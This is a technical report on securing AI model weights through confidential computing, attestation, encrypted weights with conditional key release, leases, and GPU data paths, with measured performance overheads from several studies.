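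Publishing the source code lets outsiders look for such flaws, but they also need to know that the server is running that code. Compiling the same source twice often produces slightly different files, and so different hashes, for example because the compiler inserts the time. A reproducible build removes these differences, so anyone who compiles the source gets an identical file and can calculate the expected measurement. Customers need not do this themselves because, as Trask and colleagues note, one honest person who rebuilds the software and publishes a mismatch is enough to expose a substitution.

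Reproducible builds do not cover the lowest layers. The processor's internal firmware is closed, and Gu and colleagues found that most of NVIDIA's confidential computing system is too. Trask and colleagues argue that closed processor firmware is a limited danger because it is identical for all customers and an operator cannot alter it to attack one of them. But a flaw in that firmware affects every customer at once. Higher layers can also be hard to reproduce. Trail of Bits reports that full reproducibility remains hard for WhatsApp's system. The software that Trask and colleagues used on Google's cloud is open source, but others cannot reproduce it independently because each build requires Google's private signing keys.

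With a reproducible build, attestation can show which program is running, rather than only that some fixed program is. Someone competent still has to read that program in an ordinary security review to determine whether it leaks weights.

### Proving which model answered

Ordinary attestation may not reveal which model a server is running. The measurements cover the software that the virtual machine starts with, but the machine often loads the model's weights later from a disk. A customer could therefore pay for a large model and get answers from a cheaper one. A regulator needs to check that the model in use is the one that passed its safety tests, a problem the Future of Life Institute raised in 2023.

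PAL\*M, from researchers at the University of Waterloo, Aalto University and KTH, extends the report to cover the model. When someone requests an answer with proof, the virtual machine loads the weights into protected memory and hashes them there, so that the operator cannot swap them between the check and the run. It then runs the prompt on the GPU and hashes the prompt and the answer. The processor's signed report includes these hashes, the challenge and the GPU's own report. Anyone who knows the approved model's hash can then confirm that this model produced this answer to this prompt, without seeing the weights.

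Chantasantitam and colleagues measured the cost with an Intel TDX virtual machine and one NVIDIA H100.

| Model | Task | Time without proof | Time with proof | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Single prompt | 14.5 s | 43.3 s | 198% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50-prompt session | 227.0 s | 256.2 s | 13% |
| Gemma 3 4B | Single prompt | 22.1 s | 40.6 s | 84% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 50-prompt session | 471.2 s | 489.7 s | 4% |
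| Phi-4 Mini | Single prompt | 13.4 s | 29.9 s | 123% |
| Phi-4 Mini | 50-prompt session | 232.7 s | 249.4 s | 7% |

The paper's own percentages are lower, at 46 to 66% for single prompts and 3.8 to 11.4% for sessions, because it divides the added time by the total time with proof. The added time is nearly constant for each model, so it matters little in a long session. Producing the signed reports takes about one second, and hashing the model takes most of the rest (about 27 seconds for the 15 gigabytes of Llama 3.1 8B). At the same speed, hashing a one-terabyte model would take about half an hour, so a large service would want to hash the model once and keep it in protected memory. The baseline machine already runs Intel TDX, so these figures exclude any time that TDX itself adds.

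PAL\*M can also prove which data somebody used to train or test a model. Training programs usually read records from a disk in random order, and an ordinary running hash would give a different result for each order. PAL\*M instead hashes each record *d* together with its position in the dataset and multiplies the results:

H(*d*₁ || 1) × H(*d*₂ || 2) × … × H(*d*ₙ || *n*) mod *q*

where *q* is a very large prime number. The order of multiplication does not affect the product, so any order of reading gives the same value. Including the position exposes an operator who returns record 7 when the program requests record 3. In fine-tuning (further training of an existing model), the proof added about 2% to the running time at most. A proof of fine-tuning and a proof of inference can also form a chain, which shows that a model adapted on a certain dataset later gave a certain answer.

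The researchers checked the protocol with Tamarin, a program that searches for logical flaws in security protocols, and it confirmed the properties they wanted. But they assumed in their formal model that the virtual machine and GPU were already bound, so the result does not test that link. They also excluded physical attacks, including swapping one GPU for another, and side channels, which reveal secrets through indirect evidence such as timing.

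### Attestation in international agreements

Countries that agreed to limit large-scale AI development would want evidence that the others were complying. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) draws on 18 expert interviews to describe six largely independent ways to get that evidence. One relies on security features in the chips, including secure boot and confidential computing. The others are devices that tap the network between chips, sensors that measure quantities such as power use, whistleblower programmes, national intelligence and interviews with staff.

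Attested reports are most useful for checking what a country has declared, for example that a model came from a certain training run or achieved a certain score on a safety test. They cannot reveal a secret data centre, because undeclared chips send no reports. Baker and colleagues treat the search for undeclared computing as a separate task.

Secure boot must be at least tamper-evident: a country may be able to change a chip's start-up software, but it cannot hide the change from the other parties. If altered software could still obtain a report with the approved measurements, no later report from that chip could be trusted. The country also has physical access to its chips and years to work on them. Baker and colleagues therefore call for open and thoroughly examined hardware designs for secure boot, confidential computing and tamper protection, and for ways to check that a finished chip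 matches its published design. They expect that countries could probably get around the chip-based methods until this research makes substantial progress, and that existing insecure chips might need replacing.

*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) describes another gap in attestation, which can confirm a program's origin and isolation without revealing how heavily anyone is using the GPU. The paper tests a method that needs no trusted hardware, in which an inspector sends the GPU a fresh puzzle and times the answer. A late answer suggests that the GPU is busy with something else or that somebody has sent the puzzle to another machine. The timings give only statistical hints, but they could supplement attestation where an inspector trusts neither the server nor its GPU.

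### Testing a model without seeing it

Safety testers face a smaller version of the same problem. A company may not want to hand over its weights, and a tester may not want to reveal its questions, because the company could then train its model to answer them well. *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes that both parties load their material into a TEE, which runs the test and publishes the result with an attestation. The weights can then run on a machine the company doesn't control without the tester getting a copy.

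*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes a 2024 pilot of remote attestation that the nonprofit OpenMined ran with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute). The pilot used an AMD confidential virtual machine and an NVIDIA H100 on Microsoft's cloud, with Microsoft and NVIDIA as verifiers. Neither side risked real secrets, because the small public model GPT-2 stood in for Anthropic's model and five rows of a public biology dataset stood in for the institute's questions. The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on a call, including 1 minute and 11 seconds to move the files and run the test. People spent most of the remaining time preparing and approving the code.

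In August, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) announced in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that outside organisations had tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with confidential questions. AVERI, a research institute for AI auditing, used unreleased prompts from the benchmark group MLCommons. Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own prompts about content that would be harmful in Singapore. The model ran on an H100 attached to an Intel TDX virtual machine in Google's cloud. According to the announcement, this setup hid the weights from the testers and the prompts from Google.

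The promise to Google was easier to keep than the promise to the testers. In the intended design, each party reviews the other's code before the TEE runs it. A party may redact secret code if software confirms that it calls only approved functions, none of which can send data out. But Gemini depended on proprietary functions that the team could not replace within the project, so the testers could not check all of Google's code. Trask and colleagues disclose both this and the fact that Google's own service signed and verified the attestation report. Because Google owned the model, operated the cloud and took part in verification, the testers still had to trust the company they were hiding their questions from. AVERI knew about the unchecked code and accepted the arrangement.

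## Encrypted weights and the conditional release of keys

A model's owner can control where the model runs by delivering the weights encrypted and withholding the key until the machine passes attestation. Attestation alone doesn't give the owner this control, because an operator who already has readable weights can ignore a failed check.

### Two keys for one model

Owners commonly use two keys, an arrangement called envelope encryption. A data key encrypts the weights, and a second key encrypts, or "wraps", the data key. The owner can store the wrapped data key beside the encrypted weights, and keeps the second key in a key management system, a service that encrypts and decrypts on request without revealing the key.

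A model with a trillion parameters, each stored in 8 bits, takes up one terabyte, and the encrypted file is almost the same size. The data key is 32 bytes long. Nobody can read the weights without the key, so the owner can put the encrypted file on the operator's disks, in rented cloud storage or on drives sent by post, and has to guard only the key.

The owner can replace the second key without encrypting the terabyte of weights again, because the key management system only has to unwrap the data key and wrap it with the new key. This doesn't help if somebody has already copied the data key. The owner then has to encrypt the weights again with a new data key, and the thief can still read any copy of the old file. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore advise against protecting too many copies of a model with the same key.

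They also warn that a large model can exceed the amount of data that a cipher can safely encrypt with one key. AES-GCM, a widely used cipher that detects changes to the file, also has a limit of about 69 gigabytes per operation, so a one-terabyte model must be encrypted in at least 15 pieces. The design in *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* (2026) uses AES-GCM to encrypt an adapter, a small set of extra weights that specialises a model for a task. It ties the adapter's identity, version and hash to the encrypted file. Decryption fails if anyone changes these labels, so an operator cannot pass off an old adapter as the current one.

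A thief might also store the encrypted file and wait for a breach of the key service or a computer that can break the encryption. Quantum computers threaten the public-key step, which carries the data key to the machine, more than they threaten the encryption of the weights. Corvex (2026), an AI infrastructure company, uses a quantum-resistant method for that step in its Secure Model Weights service and argues that some weights may stay valuable for decades. That seems too long for a general-purpose model, since better models usually surpass it within a year or two. The claim is more plausible for a model trained on patient records, because the records would still be private.

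### From encrypted file to running model

In the design that Pattern Labs and Anthropic published in June 2025, the TEE starts with a program that can load many models and contains no secrets. The program can already access the encrypted weights, and it gets the data key in four steps.

1. The program opens an encrypted connection to the key management system. The connection runs through the operator's software outside the TEE.
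2. It sends its attestation report, which includes a newly generated public key, and the wrapped data key.
3. The key management system checks the report, unwraps the data key and encrypts it with the new public key.
4. The program decrypts the data key with the matching private key, which exists only inside the TEE, and then decrypts the weights.

NVIDIA's 2026 reference architecture, a published design that other companies can build from, applies the same idea to servers that a customer runs. According to NVIDIA's *Scope*, the goal is to deliver an encrypted model to the customer's environment without giving the customer readable weights. The model's provider sees none of the customer's data unless the customer allows it. One version uses ordinary confidential virtual machines, and another uses Kubernetes, which many companies use to distribute programs across groups of servers. NVIDIA's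 *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* breaks the Kubernetes version into 12 steps, condensed here.

| Steps | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1–2 | The model provider builds and signs the software image, encrypts the model and writes the rules for releasing the key |
| 3–4 | The confidential computing supplier and the operator register the expected measurements, and the operator prepares the servers |
| 5–6 | Kubernetes chooses a suitable server and starts the program there in a measured confidential virtual machine |
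| 7–8 | Software in the virtual machine requests the key, obtains a nonce and collects evidence about the processor, GPU, program and settings |
| 9–10 | The key-release service checks the evidence and sends the key over a secure channel |
| 11–12 | The program reads the model inside protected memory and starts accepting requests |

In step 3, the operator helps register the values that the service will later use to check the operator's own machine, even though the owner does not trust the operator with the weights. An operator who could add a false value could get the key released to a tampered virtual machine. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* puts a separate "key-release authority" in charge of these values, and the model's owner defines the approved measurements. An owner who uses this design should check the final list of values before sending any model.

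### What NVIDIA concedes

The architecture's documentation has a page called *Limitations and Open Questions*, last updated on 1 June 2026. Its one paragraph mentions limits on container software and server configuration but no open questions, and links to a list in another document.

Most of the items in NVIDIA's list are practical. Every GPU on a server must be in confidential computing mode, so a customer with eight GPUs cannot reserve two for the locked model and use the other six normally. If a model needs several GPUs, all of them must belong to one confidential virtual machine. The software must run directly on the physical server, so a customer cannot install it inside an ordinary rented virtual machine. The GPUs also cannot exchange data directly over the server's PCI connections.

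The design does not protect against flaws in the program that serves the model. NVIDIA considers most physical attacks out of scope and advises customers to keep the servers in physically secure data centres. *Trust & Threat Model* also excludes side-channel attacks and a compromised administrator of the attestation or key-release service.

The architecture's largest concession is that it excludes physical attacks, because it is meant for servers on the customer's premises. Locks and guards can keep burglars out of the server room, but they don't protect the model owner from the customer, who controls access to it. The design therefore suits an owner who trusts the customer's management not to open the machines and wants protection from the customer's administrators and from hackers.

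### Where the key service runs

A thief does not need to know the key if a key management system holds it, because the system will decrypt the weights for anyone its access policy permits. Whoever can edit that policy can therefore obtain the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three places to run the system, which differ mainly in who can edit the policy.

The most convenient place to keep the decryption key is the owner's account with the cloud company that also hosts the model. The large cloud companies already sell key management systems, some of which can check attestation reports. Pattern Labs and Anthropic give the example of an attacker who takes over the owner's administrator account at Amazon Web Services. The attacker finds the encrypted weights in cloud storage, looks up which key protects them and edits the key's access policy to let themselves use it. The key management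 system then decrypts the weights for the attacker. The attack bypasses the TEE, even though the TEE and the encryption both work as designed. The cloud company runs the key management system and could do the same, so keeping the key there cannot protect the model from the company that hosts it.

The owner can instead run the key service on its own machine, outside that cloud. An attacker who takes over the cloud account then cannot edit the policy. But the owner's engineers have to build a secure key service and check attestation reports correctly, both of which are hard, and requests now travel over the internet. The owner's administrators remain a target because they can still change the policy.

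Several systems let the owner of a secret keep control of its keys. In *C8s*, software in the cluster checks the requesting program and forwards its attestation report to a key service run by the secret's owner, which can refuse any request. Corvex likewise leaves the keys with the company that built the model. The cloud company CoreWeave announced in October 2026 that its customers could use keys from their own equipment or from another cloud for stored data. It said it still intended to add protection for models in use on NVIDIA's Rubin servers.

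The strictest option is to run the key service inside the TEE, so that the key originates there and never leaves. An attacker who takes over an administrator's account then gains much less, because no service outside the TEE can decrypt the weights. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, RAND's two highest levels, SL4 and SL5, effectively require this design. At these levels, RAND also requires the TEE to resist physical attacks and run only prespecified, audited and signed code. The physical-attack requirement alone would rule out NVIDIA's architecture. For developers with less ambitious targets, RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) proposes 262 security controls against organised criminals and insiders. RAND expects that developers could introduce them within six to 12 months.

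Keeping the key in the TEE has its own drawbacks. Some confidential virtual machines have no protected permanent storage, so the machine holding the key has to stay on, with the key in its encrypted memory. If it fails and no other TEE holds the key, the key is lost. An owner who had destroyed every readable copy of the weights, as Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest for dangerous models, would then lose the model too. The owner also gives up the chance to approve each release, because the key is already on the operator's machine. To keep that power, the owner has to build a request for permission into the program.

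### Making the key service harder to abuse

Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend logging every decryption, wherever the key service runs. For especially risky models, they suggest keeping the service offline and connecting it only when a server needs to load the weights. An attacker with a stolen password could then use it only while the service is connected, when staff are more likely to be watching.

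An owner can also split the key between several services. If the key were the digit 7, for example, one service could hold a random digit, such as 4, and another could hold 3, so that adding them gives the key. Someone who stole only the 4 would learn nothing about the key, because the other share could be any digit from 0 to 9 and only the last digit of the sum is kept. *EigenAI* (2026), a design for AI inference that others can check, splits a decryption key in a similar way. Each service releases its share only after the TEE passes attestation. The TEE then assembles the key in memory and erases it when the work is done. *EigenAI* uses the key to protect prompts and answers, but an owner could split the key to a model's weights in the same way, so that compromising one administrator would no longer be enough to steal them.

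The owner also needs to remove flawed versions from the list of approved programs. Suppose an owner approves version 1 of the loading program, finds a flaw that exposes its memory, and approves version 2 without removing version 1. A dishonest operator can start version 1, which passes attestation and receives the key, and then use the flaw to copy the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this "Bring Your Own Vulnerable Enclave". BlackLotus used old bootloaders to bypass secure boot in much the same way. The fix is easier here because the owner can delete one entry from a list on its own server rather than update millions of machines. But deleting version 1 also locks out any customer who has not yet installed version 2.

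### The Weight Custody Manifest

In these designs, the release conditions are settings in a key service. In September 2026 OPAQUE, a confidential computing company, released the Weight Custody Manifest (WCM), an open specification for writing these conditions in a standard file that accompanies the model. Imran Siddique, the company's chief platform officer, explains the WCM in the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*.

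A manifest identifies one set of weights. It lists the approved measurements of the software that may serve them and the hardware evidence that a machine must supply, which can include evidence from a GPU. The model's builder and the custodian who runs the key-release service both sign the manifest. The service stores the identity of the manifest it is set to enforce. Without that stored identity, an operator could write a lenient manifest, sign it with new keys and present it as genuine.

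To get the model's key, the server completes the usual attestation exchange, in which it answers a single-use challenge. The service then encrypts the key so that only this server can decrypt it.

Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* distinguishes what OPAQUE tested from what the public can test. OPAQUE reports that it ran the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on separate servers with AMD and Intel processors in Microsoft's and Google's clouds. It also built its software twice independently and got identical output across 5,948 files.

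The public demonstration runs the server and the key service as one ordinary program, with invented evidence and a placeholder for the key. When Siddique ran it, the service released the placeholder to the approved software and refused a modified version because its measurement was not on the list. This shows that the rule works as written, but the demonstration involves no model or protected hardware.

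OPAQUE's public test suite has a similar limit. Its 91 cases cover the manifest's signatures, the decision to release a key, the server's behavior after release and the records linking a model to its derivatives. OPAQUE's software passes all 91, but the processor evidence in them chains to test certificates instead of Intel's or AMD's, and the suite does not check GPU signatures at all. A company could therefore pass every case with a product that fails on a real H100. The tests also cannot detect an attacker who signs false evidence with a key extracted from a genuine chip. Siddique describes the run as a self-test of OPAQUE's software rather than independent certification.

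WCM uses mostly the same cryptography as the other designs, but adds a signed record of the conditions both parties accepted, which they could consult in a later disagreement. Such a format becomes more useful when other companies write compatible software, and in September 2026 it was still a developer preview.

### Taking a key back

An owner may want to withdraw permission because a customer has stopped paying, or because someone has found a flaw in the approved software. The simplest way is to refuse the next request for the key. *C8s* allows this because it never stores a released key outside encrypted memory, so a program that restarts has to pass attestation again, and the owner can then refuse to release the key.

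Refusing to release the key does not stop a model that is already running. The machine needs the key to decrypt the weights, but once the decrypted weights are in memory, it can answer requests without the key. A server that stays on for six months after the owner withdraws permission could therefore serve the model for that whole time.

A lease solves this by giving the permission an expiry date. The program in the TEE has to renew the lease, and if it expires, the program stops answering and erases the model. An operator who removed this rule would change the program's measurement and so lose access to the key.

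Suppose a lease lasts 24 hours and the program tries to renew it every 12. A server receives its lease at 09:00 on Monday. At 10:00 the owner learns that the customer has broken the contract and decides to refuse further renewals. The server's renewal request at 21:00 fails, but the server continues to answer users until 09:00 on Tuesday, 23 hours after the owner's decision. If the operator restarts the server at noon on Monday, it has to request the key again, is refused, and cannot resume answering users.

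The owner could shorten the lease, but then a fault at the key service would stop honest customers sooner. If the service broke down just before 21:00 on Monday, its engineers would have 12 hours to repair it before the customer noticed anything.

| Lease | Renewal attempt | Longest use after withdrawal | Outage that every running server survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Never | Until the next restart | Any length |
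| 24 hours | Every 12 hours | 24 hours | Up to 12 hours |
| 1 hour | Every 30 minutes | 1 hour | Up to 30 minutes |

WCM includes leases of this kind, and the parties choose the interval. A server whose lease runs out must stop serving and erase its key. Erasing the key only prevents a restart, so the product also has to clear the decrypted weights from the processor's and GPU's memory. Siddique cautions that changing a status in the reference software does not prove that a real server has erased anything.

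Leases also need a trustworthy clock. The operator often controls a virtual machine's clock and could stop it to keep a lease from expiring. Mithril Security's 2023 prototype avoided this problem by contacting the custodian's server before every inference, but the model then cannot run without a working connection.

The end of a lease also has no effect on weights that an operator has already extracted.

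### The dispute over the key holder's power

Owners want this power because a contract is hard to enforce on someone else's server. Cooley's *Unlocking the Weights* (2026), a law firm's guide to models with downloadable weights, lists typical licence terms, which may restrict commercial use, cap the volume of use or forbid customers to train a competing model on the answers. An owner can sue over a breach but first has to discover it, which is hard when the model runs in a customer's private server room. According to a joint Microsoft and NVIDIA paper on open-weight models, described in Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026), a provider can no longer enforce its safeguards everywhere once other organisations hold the weights. NVIDIA says that with conditional key release, "the business agreement becomes enforceable".

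Controlling the keys can enforce only part of the agreement. The key-release service can require certain chips and software, and the approved program can count requests to enforce a cap on volume. But the customer receives the answers in readable form, so the keys cannot prevent the customer from using those answers to train a competing model.

Customers have reason to dislike the model owner's power to withhold keys. Entrepreneur's *Nvidia’s Open Weight Letter Is More About AI Sovereignty Than Anything*, an opinion piece in favour of open weights, argues that a business needs to control when its model changes. A company may have tested a model on hundreds of its own cases, and would have to repeat the work if the supplier replaced it. The piece does not discuss key release, but its argument also applies to an encrypted model on the customer's own server. The data stays on that server, yet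 the owner could force everyone to move to a new version by no longer issuing keys for the old one.

Critics compare such locks to digital rights management, the technology that film and music companies use to restrict copying. The free-software campaigner Richard Stallman made the same objection in 2002, when he called trusted computing "treacherous computing" because it would let companies decide what a person's own computer obeyed. Siddique's description of OPAQUE's standard, "WCM protects the model from the customer," does little to ease this concern.

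The fear of remote shut-off also has a precedent in music. In April 2008 Microsoft told customers of its closed MSN Music shop that it would stop issuing keys for their purchased songs at the end of August. The songs would still play on computers that already had keys, but customers would not be able to transfer them to new computers. After complaints, Microsoft promised to keep the key servers running until at least the end of 2011. A company using a locked AI model would face a similar problem if the model's owner went bankrupt or lost interest, and with a 24-hour lease it would have one day to find a replacement. A government could also order a company under its jurisdiction to withhold keys from customers abroad, which would be serious for a ministry or hospital that relies on the model.

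The strength of this objection depends on what the customer would otherwise use. A customer who reaches a model over the internet already depends on its owner for every answer and can be cut off immediately. For that customer, a locked model on local servers is an improvement, since prompts stay private and the service can survive a short break in relations. For a customer who could use an open-weight model of similar quality, the locked model is worse. NVIDIA compares the three options by whether they protect the provider's intellectual property, the customer's private data or both, and only confidential computing protects both. The comparison omits whether the customer can keep using the model, and open weights do best on that criterion.

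The operator can also stop the service by switching off the server or blocking its network. In *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX*, the owner and the customer each check the TEE separately, and the customer sends no prompt if its own check fails. This protects the customer's data but gives the customer little leverage against an owner who threatens to withhold the key, because a customer that has built its daily work around a model usually loses more from a stoppage than the owner does.

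A contract could reduce the imbalance by fixing the lease's length, requiring months of notice and limiting the grounds for refusal. The parties could also give the key to an independent custodian, as software companies sometimes deposit source code with a third party in case they go out of business. WCM would allow this because it has a separate signature for the custodian. The parties could require the custodian to continue renewals during a payment dispute and to stop them at once if the approved software turned out to leak weights. But the owner would then have to trust another company's administrators with the key.

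## Running the model while it stays protected

After the key-release service sends the key, the weights still have to travel from the operator's disk to the GPUs, and users' prompts have to get there too. The data is encrypted at some points on the way and unencrypted at others, where the hardware blocks anyone outside the TEE from reading it. Encrypted data stays secret even if someone records the signals on a wire, but unencrypted data is protected only as long as the hardware enforces that block.

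### The path of the weights

For example, a server might have an Intel processor and eight Blackwell-generation NVIDIA B200 GPUs. If the operator has turned on confidential computing mode, each GPU establishes a session key with the driver in the confidential virtual machine when it starts. According to NVIDIA's release notes (2025), the driver then accepts no work until the attestation software or the user marks the GPU as ready. A developer version of the mode keeps the encryption but lets programmers measure the GPU's activity in detail. These measurements could reveal secrets, so a GPU in that version fails attestation.

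The weights pass through the server in five steps.

1. On the operator's disk, the weights are encrypted with the owner's data key.
2. The program in the confidential virtual machine reads the file and decrypts it. The program can now read the weights, but the processor encrypts everything it writes to the virtual machine's memory.
3. The driver encrypts the weights again with the session key and puts them in a bounce buffer, an area of ordinary memory that the GPU can reach. The operator can read this area too, but finds only encrypted data there.
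4. The GPU copies the data out of the buffer, decrypts it and keeps it in its own memory. On a B200, the weights are probably readable there but fenced off.
5. While the model runs, the GPUs exchange intermediate results over NVLink, NVIDIA's fast connection between GPUs. Blackwell GPUs encrypt this traffic.

The bounce buffer is necessary because the processor blocks the GPU from the virtual machine's private memory. According to Nertney and Mandakolathur, the GPU can detect tampering in the buffer because each encrypted message carries a tag computed with the session key, and decryption fails if anyone has changed the message. Both ends also count the messages, so decryption fails if the operator records a message and sends it again.

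Newer hardware can avoid the bounce buffer by encrypting the connection between processor and GPU directly, but both chips have to support this.

### Whether GPU memory is encrypted

Published descriptions disagree about whether model weights stay encrypted in GPU memory. Asad and Grunseid (2026) write in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* that they do, although the two tested speed and not security. Edgeless Systems, a confidential computing company, writes that an H100 decrypts its inputs on arrival and then processes everything unencrypted. Corvex advertises "hardware-encrypted GPU memory" but also says that the weights exist in cleartext inside it.

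NVIDIA's white paper, by Nertney and Mandakolathur, mostly supports Edgeless Systems' account. It describes data being encrypted on every path into and out of Hopper and Blackwell GPUs, then decrypted once it reaches protected memory. One sentence mentions keys that encrypt and decrypt "the virtual machine and GPU memories", which could refer to either stored data or data being transferred.

The 2025 release notes are more specific, stating that the RTX PRO 6000, a Blackwell card, encrypts traffic between the GPU and its external memory. The entries for Hopper GPUs and the B200 don't include this statement. The difference makes sense physically, because the RTX PRO 6000 has separate memory chips on its circuit board, where somebody could attach a probe, while the H100 and B200 have their memory in the same sealed package as the processor. For the B200, however, the conclusion that this traffic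 is unencrypted is an inference from NVIDIA not mentioning encryption.

| Chips | GPU memory | NVLink traffic |
|---|---|---|
| H100 and H200 (Hopper) | Readable but fenced off | Unencrypted |
| B200 and B300 (Blackwell) | Probably readable but fenced off | Encrypted for up to eight GPUs |
| RTX PRO 6000 (Blackwell) | Encrypted | None, as the card has no NVLink |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | Unclear | Encrypted across 72 GPUs |

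VentureBeat reports that the NVL72 system in Rubin, NVIDIA's newest generation, encrypts every bus (shared data connection). NVIDIA says only that the system "protects" GPU memory, which could mean blocking access to the memory without encrypting it.

The hardware in Hopper and Blackwell GPUs blocks outside access to the protected memory and turns off the debugging port and performance counters. The server's management controller can still monitor the card's health, but it cannot read the data being processed. The session keys disappear when the virtual machine shuts down or the GPU resets.

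Hopper's unencrypted NVLink mainly puts users' data at risk. Once the model has loaded, the GPUs mostly exchange intermediate results derived from prompts, while the weights stay in place.

### The path of a prompt

Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer* describes how a prompt travels through the company's encrypted service. After checking the machine's attestation, the user's software encrypts the prompt with a key from inside the TEE. Cohere's network equipment forwards the prompt but cannot read it. The program in the confidential virtual machine decrypts the prompt, splits it into tokens and sends them to the GPU through the encrypted channel.

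The GPU calculates one token of the answer at a time. Each new token normally returns to the virtual machine through a bounce buffer, again encrypted. The program turns the tokens into text, then encrypts the answer for the user. The approved program can therefore read both the prompt and the answer.

### Why the GPU needs readable numbers

Inference needs readable weights and inputs because ordinary encryption doesn't preserve arithmetic. Suppose a weight is 3 and an input is 4, and a toy cipher adds the secret number 5 to each, giving 8 and 9. The GPU multiplies these to get 72, and subtracting the secret gives 67 instead of the correct product, 12.

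Addition does work with this cipher. The GPU adds 8 and 9 to get 17, and subtracting the secret twice gives 7, which is 3 plus 4. Homomorphic encryption uses far more complicated ciphers that preserve both addition and multiplication, so the owner would not have to rely on a barrier inside the GPU.

Homomorphic encryption can increase both running time and data size by up to 10,000 times, according to *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025). At that rate, an answer that normally takes 10 seconds would take almost 28 hours, and a one-terabyte model could grow to 10 petabytes. Even small image-recognition models take minutes to process an encrypted input. Homomorphic encryption also doesn't show whether the operator performed the right calculation. The paper concludes that TEEs are currently the only practical way to protect large language model inference.

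### Where confidential computing loses time

Inside a TEE, the GPU calculates at almost full speed because it works on unencrypted data. Asad and Grunseid of Confidential.ai compared runs with protection on and off on one server with eight B200 GPUs. They traced nearly all the delay to communication between the CPU and the GPUs and between the GPUs themselves.

Loading the model is much slower with protection. In one test, data moved from the processor to the GPUs at 3.5 gigabytes a second, compared with 51.6 without it. If eight GPUs shared a one-terabyte model, each would need about 36 seconds instead of 2.4 to load its 125 gigabytes. But the weights then stay in GPU memory, so users notice the delay only when the service starts.

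During inference, launching tasks on the GPU can cost more time. Producing one token for each waiting user may require nearly 200 separate tasks, and the processor sends each instruction through an encrypted channel. Launching a task took 3.45 microseconds without protection and 15.7 with it, an increase of about 12.3 microseconds. If *t* is the normal time for one step, *n* is the number of launches and *c* is the extra time per launch, then

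share of throughput lost = *nc* / (*t* + *nc*)

where throughput is the number of tokens the server produces per second.

Asad and Grunseid tested this with Qwen3.5-9B, a small language model, on one B200 answering eight requests at once. A step normally took 4.51 milliseconds and required about 185 launches. An extra 12.3 microseconds per launch should add 2.28 milliseconds to each step, which matches the measured delay. This delay reduced the server's throughput by 34%.

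Larger batches reduce this loss because one set of launches serves every request in the batch. If a larger batch made the same step last 20 milliseconds, the delay would still be about 2.28 milliseconds, but the loss would fall to 10%.

Software can also combine the launches using a feature called CUDA graphs, which records a sequence of GPU tasks in advance and starts them all with one instruction. In a test program with 181 tasks per step, protection made each step take 2.41 times as long without this feature and 1.04 times as long with it.

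Returning each token to the processor causes another delay. Normally, the GPU starts on the next token while the previous one is still being copied to the processor. With protection on, standard serving software waits for the encrypted copy to finish, and the GPU is idle in the meantime. This reduced the throughput of Qwen3-8B on one B200 by 34 to 39%. Asad and Grunseid changed the software so that a separate thread handles the copy, which cut the time per token from 8.68 to 5.63 milliseconds, about the same as without protection.

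Protection lowers power draw but increases the energy needed to produce an answer, contrary to their conclusion that it does not increase energy use because an idle GPU draws less power. In the unmodified Qwen3-8B test with 64 requests at once, power fell from 687 to 543 watts, but throughput fell proportionally more, from 11,137 to 6,805 tokens a second. By these figures, each token needed about 29% more energy.

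Unlike the launch delay, the slowdown from encrypting traffic between GPUs grows with batch size, because a larger batch sends more data over NVLink. Encryption reduced NVLink's speed by about 10 to 18%. Asad and Grunseid ran MiniMax-M2.7, a model with 229 billion parameters, on all eight GPUs and found no measurable loss of speed with one or eight simultaneous requests and a 5.4% loss with 64 or 128.

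The length of the answer mattered more. With 32 requests at once, the loss was 14.4% for 256-token answers but 1.1% for 2,048-token answers. The GPUs exchange the most data while they process the prompt, and a long answer spreads the resulting delay over more tokens. Using four GPUs instead of eight also cut the loss from about 3% to 1.5%, and the server kept 94% of its throughput.

### Measured losses

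In July 2026 NVIDIA published its own tests in *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down*. The tests used Qwen3.5-397B, a much larger model, on a server with B300 GPUs. The table compares the share of throughput lost in these and other tests.

| Tester | Model and hardware | Load | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA (vendor's own) | Qwen3.5-397B, B300 server | 1,024 tokens in, 1,024 out; 4–256 requests | 2.0–7.5% |
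| NVIDIA (vendor's own) | Qwen3.5-397B, B300 server | 8,192 tokens in, 1,024 out; 4–256 requests | 1.0–3.6% |
| Asad and Grunseid | MiniMax-M2.7, eight B200s | 1,024 tokens in, 2,048 out; 32 requests | About 3% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Qwen3-8B, one B200, unmodified software | 16–64 requests | 34–39% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Qwen2.5-72B, one B200, modified software | 1,024 tokens in, 256 out; 1–32 requests | Under 1% |
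| Chrapek and colleagues | Llama 2, H100 | Various | 4–8% |
| Chrapek and colleagues | Llama 2, one Intel processor with TDX | 1,024 tokens in, 128 out | 5.5–10.7% |

NVIDIA advertises that a protected system reaches "up to 98%" of the performance of an unprotected one, but its detailed results range from 92.5% to 99%. For the shorter prompts, the performance loss rose from 2.0% with batches of four requests to 7.5% with batches of 128, then fell to 4.6% with batches of 256. Larger batches therefore do not reliably reduce the loss on a server with several GPUs.

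Two choices may make NVIDIA's results look better than those a customer would get. NVIDIA turned off a feature that speeds up communication between GPUs in the unprotected run used for comparison. It also lists the delay before the first token among its measurements but leaves that delay out of its table of results. A user would notice the delay, and Asad and Grunseid found that encryption between GPUs adds the most overhead while the model processes the prompt.

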